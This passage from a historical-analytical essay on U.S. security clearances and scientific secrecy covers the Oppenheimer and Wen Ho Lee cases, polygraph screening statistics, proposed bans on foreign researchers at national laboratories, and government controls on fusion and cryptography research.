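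Thomas Murray cast the fourth vote. In his separate *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Thomas E. Murray* (1954), he measured the loyalty of people in atomic work by their obedience to security rules, and by that standard he called Oppenheimer disloyal. But he completely rejected the hydrogen bomb charge, because "Government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm" for a policy.

According to the majority opinion, neither the commission nor the Gray Board gave weight to Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to accept about the Gray Board, since two of its three members had listed his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme among their four reasons. One of the commission's own examples also came from the dispute over the bomb. Glenn Seaborg, a committee member who missed the October 1949 meeting, had written beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should hold back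 from developing the bomb, and Oppenheimer had left this out of the committee's report.

### Smyth's dissent

Henry Smyth, the physicist among the commissioners, voted to restore the clearance. Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth*, argued that character and associations matter only if they make a person more likely to reveal secrets. Government agents had followed Oppenheimer, checked his mail and monitored his calls for much of the previous eleven years, and nothing in the record indicated that he had ever revealed a secret.

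Smyth called the Chevalier lie "inexcusable" but found nothing like it since. The "persistent" associations consisted of two visits with the Chevaliers, occasional evenings with his brother and a few meetings with former students, some of them by chance. Smyth thought the Lambert charge relied on a garbled transcript. Seaborg had raised no objection when the committee reviewed its advice that December, and Oppenheimer had left Seaborg's letter in the files he turned over to the commission. Smyth warned that declaring a man a security risk on such grounds set "a dangerous precedent".

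The majority could have answered that surveillance had also found nothing on Fuchs, so officials have to consider honesty as well. But officials had known about Oppenheimer's lie since 1946, and he had passed three reviews after that. The Paris visit was new, and the hearing brought out further details, but the bigger changes since 1947 were the stricter standard and the powerful enemies Oppenheimer had made through his advice. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay, concludes that officials reinvestigated him because he stood for "a way of thinking" that a dominant faction disliked. Its writer had suspected Oppenheimer's motives for opposing the bomb until the transcript came out.

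### The unfair hearing and the 2022 order

The board members spent the week before the hearing reading the government's files on Oppenheimer. They went over the FBI material with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, but refused to let Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. Robb had a clearance and Garrison did not, so Robb could question witnesses from secret documents that Garrison had never seen. The defence lawyers had to leave the room at least three times, which left Oppenheimer unrepresented. Campbell partly blamed the defence, which had taken more than sixty days to submit its clearance papers.

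Robb also surprised Oppenheimer with transcripts of his 1943 interviews, which security officers had secretly recorded. According to the History News Network's summary of a book by the historian McMillan, the FBI bugged Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed the information to the other side. His right to counsel protected him much less if his opponents could learn his defence in advance.

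Gray had promised witnesses confidentiality, but in June the commission published the 992-page transcript. A congressman said it did so because Zuckert had left a summary of the testimony on a train and officials feared it had leaked, though other sources denied this. The majority still considered the hearing "just", noting that Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness.

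On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the commission had failed to follow its own rules in ways that were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She did not rule on "the substantive merits of the case", so the order does not establish that Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance or that he was honest about Chevalier. She also affirmed his loyalty, which the Gray Board had already affirmed unanimously in 1954.

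### What the courts will review

ClearanceJobs recounts that officials accused William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who managed a company making military equipment, of associating with Communists and revoked his clearance. He also lost his job, because the company's contracts required it to keep uncleared people off its premises. Oppenheimer could at least confront the witnesses against him, but Greene could not see much of the evidence at his hearings or question the people who had supplied it.

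Greene won his case in the Supreme Court, *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). In an opinion by Chief Justice Earl Warren, the court held that the government could not deprive a man of his profession in this way without explicit authorisation from the president or Congress. The justices did not decide whether the Constitution guarantees such a hearing. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the court said it had decided Greene's case on the lack of authorisation, and it let the Navy bar a cafeteria worker from a weapons factory without a hearing.

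Eisenhower responded to the Greene ruling in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which entitles contractors' employees to a hearing with the cross-examination that Greene never had. The hearing is much like the one for a Q clearance today and has a similar exception for confidential informants. A department head can still deny access without the full procedure if national security requires it.

The order gave employees a fairer hearing, but they still had little chance of getting a judge to overrule the result. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, mainly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him. The board that hears federal employees' appeals decided it could not review the merits of the refusal, partly because an executive order left such decisions to the heads of agencies, according to a Justice Department court filing. The Supreme Court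 agreed in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). It held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch is responsible for predicting whether a person might endanger secrets, unless Congress says otherwise.

Courts can still make an agency follow its own procedures. The law is less settled on how far they can hear a claim that a clearance refusal violated the Constitution, for example by punishing speech. An adviser in Oppenheimer's position today might therefore win a case over withheld documents, but would find it much harder to get a judge to consider whether officials had used an old lie as a pretext.

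### The effect on scientists' advice

Scientists reacted to the Gray Board's verdict at once. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a protest petition in a day, and the total reached 492, more than half of the scientific staff. The council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared later punishment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Members of the Federation of American Scientists in Illinois expected physicists to face charges soon just for associating with Oppenheimer.

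These statements are good evidence of what scientists feared in 1954, but weak evidence of what they did afterwards. Many of the people who made them already supported Oppenheimer, and the petition also shows that hundreds of weapons scientists were still willing to dissent in public. Historians have argued that scientists in government kept to narrow technical questions after the hearing. This is difficult to test because people who soften their advice or turn down a post seldom record why. The effect of one hearing is also difficult to separate from that of the wider campaign against Communists.

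Hans Bethe, who issued the Physical Society's statement as its president, later joined Eisenhower's own science advisory committee. But Bethe was already eminent, and a young physicist with a Communist brother might not have spoken out. Many physicists shunned Teller for testifying against Oppenheimer, and this may have made others reluctant to testify about a colleague at all.

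## Wen Ho Lee, the polygraph and the accuracy of screening

In the 1990s the FBI and the Department of Energy were searching for an unidentified spy and came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist who worked on weapons computer codes at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but he spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling classified information. The investigators' task differed from that of the Oppenheimer board, which knew most of the facts about Oppenheimer and argued over what they meant.

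### How Lee became the main suspect

In 1995 American analysts concluded that China had obtained details of the W-88, a compact warhead that the Navy carries on submarine missiles. The Department of Energy asked a group of weapons designers to review the evidence. The department never shared their limited conclusions with the FBI and gave it a misleading account of the suspected loss. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who reviewed the investigation for the Attorney General, concluded that the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2001). He found that the FBI had overlooked other possible sources of the leak because the department had misinformed it.

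Lee was an obvious person to investigate. He had visited China in 1986 and 1988, and the FBI had first investigated him in the early 1980s, after he telephoned a scientist at another weapons laboratory whom it suspected of spying for China. Bellows agreed that Lee warranted investigation, but criticised how the FBI and the Department of Energy conducted it.

The investigation was also slow. After the Justice Department turned down its request for a surveillance warrant in 1997, the FBI did little on the case until December 1998, when a congressional committee was about to criticise how officials had handled it. An examiner working for the Department of Energy then gave Lee a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The examiner concluded that Lee was truthful when he denied spying. FBI examiners later read the same charts and disagreed.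 In February 1999 the FBI ran its own test and concluded that Lee was being deceptive.

By then FBI investigators in New Mexico had told headquarters that they doubted Lee was the spy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hearings Reveal FBI Had Doubts Lee Was China Spy*. Los Alamos fired him in March anyway, and officials identified him as the prime suspect. In April the FBI extended its search beyond Los Alamos. When the Congressional Research Service (2000) reviewed the case in December, the FBI still hadn't solved it and was looking mainly at missile secrets, the Pentagon and defence contractors.

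### What Lee did with classified files

After Lee lost his job, FBI agents searched his computer and found that he had copied a large collection of weapons codes and data from the laboratory's secure network to an open one, and from there to portable tapes. Several tapes were missing. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups and had thrown the missing ones away. In his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, he describes the offence he admitted as using an unsecure computer to download national defence information onto a tape and keeping it.

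Experts disagreed about how much harm the tapes could do. Stephen Younger, a senior weapons manager at Los Alamos, told the court that in the wrong hands the codes could change the "global strategic balance". A retired weapons designer testified for the defence that nearly all the information was already public. Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, used Younger's testimony to explain why the case mattered.

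The laboratory had also given many of the files only a provisional label, "protect as restricted data", and classified them after the investigation began. On the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the files were secret regardless of their label, but the label is relevant to what Lee thought he was copying.

Lee had a Q clearance and authorised access to the codes, so another background investigation would probably not have stopped him, but a computer network that blocked transfers from its secure side to its open side would have.

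### Solitary confinement and the judge's apology

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts on December 10, 1999. Thirty-nine of them were under the Atomic Energy Act and could have brought life sentences. The court refused him bail. In August 2000 an FBI agent admitted giving incorrect testimony that Lee had deceived a colleague to use the colleague's computer. The admission weakened the case for keeping Lee in jail.

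On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to 278 days, one day less than he had already served, as ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports. "I sincerely apologize to you," Parker told him, and said that officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". Parker also called the offence "a serious crime" for which Lee deserved punishment, according to the transcript in The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000). Two days later President Clinton criticised the long detention, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lee's Detention Ran Counter to U.S. Values, Clinton Says*.

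Lee sued the government over leaks to the press and settled in 2006 for $1.65 million. Five news organisations contributed $750,000 of that, although Lee had not sued them, according to Gerjuoy in *Wen Ho Lee's Settlement*.

### The effect on Asian American scientists

Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Gehrke (2001) reports in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* that Bellows found racial bias had not influenced their decision to focus on Lee. Both men could be partly right. An investigator looking for people with contacts in China will find more of them among scientists of Chinese descent, even without any prejudice against them.

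Many Asian American scientists saw the case as discrimination. In 2000 Asian American academic groups urged scientists to stop applying for jobs at the national laboratories, and Los Alamos reported fewer Asian applicants. The laboratories were also expanding polygraph testing and introducing other unpopular security measures at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the Lee case caused.

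### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Congress responded to the case by requiring polygraph tests for many more Department of Energy employees. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether the tests worked. The council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes the polygraph has an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. That is higher than the evidence supports.

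Examiners must decide how strong a reaction has to be to count as failing. The table compares a sensitive setting, which catches most of the spies, with a strict one, which passes most of the innocent people.

| Result | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
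| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The sensitive setting fails 80 percent of the spies, or eight out of ten, and 16 percent of the loyal employees, or about 1,600 out of 9,990. Before the test, any given employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Because spies are five times as likely to fail as loyal employees, failing raises that chance about fivefold, to 1 in 200, so a person who fails is still almost certainly innocent.

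The same test would be far more useful if spies were common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 employees were spies, it would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 1,440 of the other 9,000. More than a third of the people who failed would then be spies.

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass. An official who skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

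At the sensitive setting, testing all of the Department of Energy's nearly 121,000 Q and L clearance holders would flag more than 19,000 people. Investigators would then have to find the few spies, if any, among them.

A second test would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Some innocent people fail because the test makes them anxious, and it may well do so again. Doctors who screen for rare diseases usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The council thought combining the polygraph with other screening methods should in theory catch more deception, but it found no serious studies of the idea.

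### Why the real test is probably worse

The National Research Council called the evidence on the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak". It based its estimates of accuracy on 57 studies, most of which asked people about a specific event, such as a mock crime. A question like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but screening questions are vaguer. An employee asked whether she has ever revealed classified information may worry about a careless remark and react as if she were lying. A laboratory volunteer caught lying also has much less to lose than a real spy.

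Truthful people may also react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or know that others think they are guilty. By February 1999, Lee had reason to think both applied to him, although nobody can say whether this affected his polygraph result.

Spies can train for the polygraph. Ana Montes, who later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, took practice polygraphs in Cuba in 1985 to learn how to avoid revealing herself. She reported to the Cubans for 17 years. But the polygraph sometimes helps catch a spy. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who had been selling secrets to Russia, did not pass a routine test in October 1995. Investigators then examined his travel and finances, and arrested him the following year. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department, describes both cases.

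Nicholson's case fits the council's advice that if officials screen with the polygraph at all, they should use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The council judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for employee screening and warned that too much faith in it could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

The Department of Energy first proposed to keep its polygraph programme largely unchanged. In 2006, under pressure from Congress, it adopted a narrower rule that limited most testing to people in intelligence work and cases where officials had a specific reason to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding the programme and abolishing screening among the options for Congress.

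### The record of cleared Americans who spied

The polygraph is only one part of vetting, and the history of American espionage shows more broadly what vetting misses. Herbig used news reports, court records and other public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. By her figures, about two-thirds of them (138) held a clearance when they began. The percentages below group the offenders by the year they started.

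| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Volunteered to spy | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money was the main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |

The rising share of spies without clearances doesn't show that vetting improved, because Herbig counts more kinds of offence in the later years, including export control breaches. Also, of the 62 spies without clearances, 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets, and another ten relied on secrets they remembered from when they had access themselves.

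Few of the spies seem to have taken their jobs in order to spy. Fischer's *Espionage* describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 offenders, most of them in prison. None had entered a position of trust intending to spy. A federal commission on secrecy led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reached a similar conclusion in 1997. The commission's *Personnel Security* names two exceptions, Karl Koecher and Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who were already foreign agents when the government hired them.

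Both studies predate the exposure of two important Cuban spies. Montes had trained in Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Kendall Myers agreed to spy in the late 1970s, and his Cuban recruiter told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance and was not arrested until 2009. People who take cleared jobs in order to spy may therefore be more common than the studies of the 1990s suggested, especially if they are better than other spies at avoiding capture.

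Still, if most spies decide to spy after they are hired, the government should shift effort from the first investigation to what happens later. The Moynihan Commission recommended this, along with better help for employees in trouble. It cited James Hall, a soldier later convicted of espionage, who reportedly sought treatment for alcoholism but gave up after a counsellor warned that it could hurt his career.

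Money has been the most common motive, but offenders have rarely become rich. Of the recent offenders for whom payment information is available, 68 percent received nothing. Some never asked for payment, and others were caught before they were paid. Other motives included resentment at work, a wish to please someone and a desire for recognition, and the same person often had more than one motive.

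Surveillance and tips account for about 60 percent of the known ways investigators detected the 209. A failed polygraph is rare enough that Herbig groups it with "other" methods. These figures are incomplete because counterintelligence agencies often conceal how they found a spy.

The known cases also suggest that the council's example made the polygraph look more useful than it is. About 3.2 million people held clearances in 1993, and Herbig's figures include only 50 cleared people who began spying during the 1980s. The council's rate of one spy in a thousand would require more than sixty undiscovered spies for each known one. If the true rate were one in 10,000, only about one in 2,000 people who failed the test at the sensitive setting would be a spy.

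### Foreign relatives and other warning signs

The rarity of spies causes the same problem for the facts that adjudicators consider. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that in an older set of 148 cases, 39 percent of offenders had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among cleared people in general. This gives officials some reason to ask about foreign relatives. But in most of the cases the relative had nothing to do with the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

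Suppose four of the council's ten spies had relatives abroad, as did one in ten loyal employees. Refusing clearance to everyone with foreign relatives would stop four spies and exclude about 1,000 loyal people. Adjudicators avoid many of these exclusions by judging the whole person, but nobody has shown how accurately they can pick out the few who would spy.

### Three later cases at the weapons laboratories

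Peter Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, confessed to the FBI in October 1997. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001), he had told Chinese scientists in Beijing hotel rooms in 1985 about devices used to simulate nuclear explosions. In May 1997 he also gave China classified information about detecting submarines. He spent a year in a halfway house, while Wen Ho Lee spent nine months in solitary confinement even though no one had shown that he gave China anything.

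Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni left Los Alamos in 1988. About twenty years later he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons, but he was dealing with an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and received five years in prison. The government can end a scientist's access to new secrets in a day, but the scientist keeps the knowledge he already has, as Mascheroni did.

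Turab Lookman, another Los Alamos scientist, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying to a counterintelligence officer about his involvement with a Chinese programme to recruit scientists. He received probation, and prosecutors did not charge him with passing secrets. As his case shows, security questions are also useful because a false answer gives the government grounds to act without proving espionage.

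### The people vetting keeps out

Studies of spies leave out people whom vetting stopped before they could spy. An official may have refused a clearance to a man with gambling debts who would have sold secrets, or a foreign agent may have decided not to risk the questionnaire. George Koval, the wartime spy who turned down a job at Dayton as checks tightened, is a rare visible case of deterrence.

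The polygraph can help with screening even if its charts are unreliable, because people who believe in it may confess or stay away. The National Research Council accepted that it probably deters some violations and produces admissions. In 1993 the National Security Agency told the White House that more than 95 percent of what it learned about unsuitable people came from voluntary admissions made in connection with the test. The Moynihan Commission also cites a study of background investigations which found that, in 81 percent of the cases where damaging information emerged, the person under investigation had supplied it.

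This is a good reason not to judge vetting only by the spies who got through. But it doesn't show that most of the people vetting excludes were dangerous. An applicant who admits to using drugs may fail to meet the standards even if they were never likely to spy. The deterrent is also weakest against a trained agent, who knows how often the polygraph is wrong.

### Chinese nationals in the national laboratories

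Congress is now debating whether to keep Chinese citizens out of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, which do much unclassified research as well as weapons work. About 3,200 received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents, according to LatestLY. This permission is not a security clearance and does not let them see Restricted Data.

In January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban them, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office (*Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The senators were particularly worried about the theft of AI research, according to The Washington Times (2026). They argue that vetting can't solve the problem, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and Beijing intimidates people abroad. An honest researcher could pass every check and come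 under pressure a year later. The senators also doubt that the department can properly vet so many people.

Cotton and four other senators had already proposed a ban in the Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act). It would apply to citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but not to U.S. permanent residents, according to NTD's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Ban Chinese Researchers From National Labs*. In June 2026 Cotton and Senator Mike Lee said that Democrats were blocking it in committee (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). A House version followed in August. The Washington Free Beacon (2026) reports that it would admit people whom both the department and the FBI had expressly cleared.

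A ban would stop any Chinese spy who tried to enter as a visiting researcher, but if ten of the 3,200 visitors were spies, it would also exclude 3,190 honest ones. Supporters might accept that, since losing access to a laboratory is much less serious than going to jail, but the laboratories would also lose those researchers' work. The ban would not have applied to Wen Ho Lee or Peter Lee, who were both American citizens. It would also exempt permanent residents with parents in China, even though Beijing could pressure those residents in the same way.

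At a Senate hearing reported by the South China Morning Post, Paul Dabbar, a former senior Department of Energy official, proposed a ban with waivers. Waivers would let the laboratories keep some valuable researchers, but to decide who gets one, the department would have to do the vetting that the senators say it can't do.

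## Nuclear-style controls in universities and private laboratories

The visiting scientists Senator Cotton wants to keep out do unclassified work inside government laboratories. Since 1946 the government has also tried to control people at universities and private companies, including physics students, fusion researchers, cryptographers and biologists. Most had never agreed to keep secrets, and many could have switched subjects if the rules became too burdensome.

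### Loyalty checks on physics students

In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission began paying for fellowships to train young scientists. The National Research Council chose the fellows for their scientific ability and did not try to find out their politics, as Oppenheimer explained in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* (1949). The fellows worked in fields that didn't involve Restricted Data, so the commission had no security reason to investigate them.

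In May 1949 Congress learned that one of them, Hans Freistadt, was openly a Communist. Freistadt, a 23-year-old naturalised citizen from Austria, taught physics part-time at the University of North Carolina. Time reported that he had received $1,600 to study general relativity. It quoted David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, as replying "I would" when a congressman asked whether he would keep a Communist in school at government expense.

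Congress's argument for checking the fellows was that taxpayers were paying for their training and some would probably go on to secret work. But those fellows would need a clearance first, and the FBI would investigate them then. Oppenheimer wrote that if the commission occasionally gave a fellowship to a Communist, there could be "no question of any jeopardy to security".

On August 2 the Senate approved an amendment from Senator Joseph O'Mahoney by voice vote. The amendment, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949), barred the commission from funding anyone who advocated the violent overthrow of the government or belonged to an organisation that did, and it required an investigation of every fellow. The federation pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act already required a full investigation of people with access to secret atomic information, so the amendment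 could only be aimed at fellows without such access. The amendment dealt with loyalty and did not mention national security.

Many opponents accepted vetting for secret work. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Teachers Hit Proposals for Loyalty Oath*, members of a teachers' union agreed that the government should check a fellow who was going to see classified material, "but not before". They objected to making a person's politics a condition of studying physics.

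Congress enacted the amendment later that month. The National Research Council then stopped running the fellowships, and the commission cut the programme back. The check was also poorly suited to finding spies, because it could easily identify a man like Freistadt, who told people he was a Communist, but miss one as discreet as Klaus Fuchs.

In 1950 the House tried to extend nuclear-style controls to the proposed National Science Foundation, which would fund university research and have nothing to do with atomic energy. Physics Today reported that one amendment barred foreign nationals from any association with the foundation until the FBI had given them full clearance. The FBI objected to certifying the people it investigated. In The Harvard Crimson's *Four Professors Protest Loyalty Check*, the chairman of Harvard's physics department regretted that the FBI would be vetting large numbers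 of people whose work was not secret.

Congress dropped the FBI clearances from the final law but required the foundation's fellows to swear an oath of allegiance and sign a statement about their political affiliations. It repealed that requirement in 1988, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

### Companies with access to Restricted Data

Private companies faced much the same security rules as weapons scientists, but in the 1950s most had a good reason to accept them. A company that wanted to build reactors needed information that the government had spent years and a great deal of money producing. To use Restricted Data under one of the access permits of 1955, a company had to protect the data and obtain clearances for its employees. The permits became less important for reactor builders as the commission declassified most of what they needed.

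The commission was much stricter about gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. A centrifuge plant uses less power than a gaseous diffusion plant and is easier to hide, so it would suit a country that wanted to enrich uranium for a bomb in secret. Several American companies worked on centrifuges at their own expense in the 1960s, but the commission stopped this work in 1967 because it feared the technology would spread. It allowed private work again in the early 1970s, when it wanted private industry to build enrichment plants.

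The companies had done nothing wrong and their employees had been cleared, but this did not protect their research. A clearance assures the government that a person will probably keep a secret, but the government may still not want more people to know it.

### KMS Fusion and privately produced secrets

The commission also restricted ideas from outside its programme. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had worked at Los Alamos and the Defense Department. In 1968 the commission asked him to attend a fusion conference organised by the Soviet Union, and he came back excited about using lasers to produce fusion energy. Scienceline (2015), drawing on Wellerstein's research, reports that the commission was not interested. Brueckner instead got money for theoretical studies from the Defense Department. When his computer simulations looked promising, he turned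 to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor turned entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries.

Brueckner and Siegel wanted to develop a method in which lasers heat the outside of a tiny pellet of hydrogen isotopes. The surface blows off, which drives the rest of the pellet inwards until the nuclei fuse. Some of the physics is the same as in a hydrogen bomb, so the commission regarded much of the subject as Restricted Data.

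In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Laser Classification Panel Information Meeting* (1970), officials noted that American scientists outside the programme, and some scientists abroad, were doing extensive work on laser fusion. Some were following the same paths as the weapons designers and were therefore "becoming involved in activities which are classified". The officials held that the rules applied to all American citizens, including those with no government sponsorship, so a physicist could break them by developing their own ideas about energy.

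Brueckner recalled in an oral history for the American Institute of Physics that he went to the commission's headquarters and told its director of classification what the company was seeing. KMS also tried to patent the work. The company needed the commission's permission to pursue its own research, and the commission eventually approved its plan to continue.

KMS is an imperfect example of a private discovery. Brueckner had done weapons work, the Defense Department had paid for his early studies, and he held a classified contract that he could not take to his university. The commission could reasonably suspect that government secrets had influenced his thinking. But it read the Act broadly enough to cover even a physicist who had never seen a classified document.

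The weapons laboratories disagreed on how much to classify. In a letter included in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Laser Classification Panel* (1971), Michael May of the Livermore laboratory described a "wide diversity of opinion here, as elsewhere". Secrecy about laser fusion might protect weapon designs, but it kept energy researchers from checking one another's results.

In May 1974 KMS announced that it had compressed pellets with a laser and detected what it believed were fusion neutrons, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) found that the company had met the terms of its 1976 and 1977 government contracts and made several unique contributions to making laser targets.

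The government kept significant parts of its laser fusion research secret until December 1993, when the Department of Energy decided to declassify some of them. Researchers in Japan and Germany were then "finally getting a more detailed look" at Livermore's experiments, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). The commission had known since at least 1970 that foreign scientists were working on the subject. Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle to fusion power, because the technical problem turned out to be much harder than Brueckner had hoped. Still, it put American companies in an odd position, since their foreign competitors did not need the commission's permission.

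### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Cryptography has never had an equivalent of Restricted Data. Until the 1970s there was hardly any need for one, because the NSA and its allies employed most of the people doing advanced work. Then academics such as Martin Hellman of Stanford University began publishing on public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

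Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects he should leave alone, but its staff would not tell him because the answer would have revealed something. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. He warned that papers due at a symposium that autumn might break arms export rules, which also covered technical information about codes. A lawyer at Stanford concluded that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the executive order on classification prevented the university's researchers from publishing unclassified work. The lawyer thought that only the arms export law might apply, and only if a court interpreted it broadly.

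The IEEE went ahead. Some faculty members presented their graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend them if the government took action, which it never did. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) describes this and adds that Admiral Bobby Inman, then NSA director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written the letter on his own initiative. Even so, the letter had made students worry about whether they could safely give a talk.

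The government had stronger legal powers over inventors. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers its disclosure harmful. Someone who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 George Davida, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one of these orders for an encryption device, six months after his university applied for the patent.

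Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received another secrecy order for a device that scrambled voice calls. They were first told the Army was responsible. Their lawyer later learned from government files that the Army's representative had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was behind the order, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, which reported it in September 1978. Davida's university also protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders that year.

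Publicity helped these inventors because they had little hope of a legal remedy. An agency's opinion that an invention was sensitive stood until the agency reversed it, and by 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. An inventor who lacked a university's support or a journalist's interest might have complied.

Inman wanted Congress to give the NSA authority over cryptographic research similar to the government's authority over nuclear research. He argued that if foreign governments learned from American journals how to make better codes, the United States would lose intelligence it relied on, and punishing the writer afterwards would not restore it. The Stanford researchers replied that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security, according to a summary in The Encryption Compendium. American companies were starting to send valuable information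 over networks and needed good codes to protect it.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* urged Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptology. But the NSA's proposal did not fit the aims of Congress or the Carter administration, and no law followed.

The NSA also tried to influence the research through funding. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes how the agency sought in 1980 to fund some mathematical projects that researchers had submitted to the National Science Foundation. Researchers feared that the NSA would then attach conditions about publication. Congress had used the same kind of influence over the physics fellowships in 1949, since a government can choose which researchers to fund even in subjects it can't classify.

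In early 1981 a group of academics and NSA representatives convened by the American Council on Education recommended, as a compromise, that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

Many authors cooperated, and the NSA objected to few papers. Researchers could easily accept the system mainly because the agency had so little power to enforce it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. One of the paper's outside readers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Nobody was prosecuted, and the paper remained public.

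Compulsory government review worked no better. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the government clashed with academics over review clauses in research grants, restrictions on contact with foreign visitors and NSA checks on conference material.

The NSA faced a harder task than the Atomic Energy Commission had. A country that learned how to design a bomb still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, but anyone who understood a new cipher could program it into an ordinary computer. The NSA would have had to stop the spread of cryptography through secrecy alone. That secrecy would also have deprived the public of methods that academics published in those years, which later protected online shopping and banking.

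### Directive 189

The dispute over codes was part of a wider worry that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons. Officials began to discuss controlling unclassified scientific papers and conversations. The National Academies' 1982 report advised against relying on secrecy, which its panel thought would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology. That December, the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered officials to study how to protect "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information.

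President Reagan set the policy on controlling federally funded fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work.

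Suppose a federal agency pays a professor to study a new material and then worries that a rival could use it in missiles. The agency can classify the project, which means she needs a clearance, a secure room and cleared assistants. Otherwise, it must let her publish and discuss her results, and it can't quietly ask her to keep foreign students away from the project.

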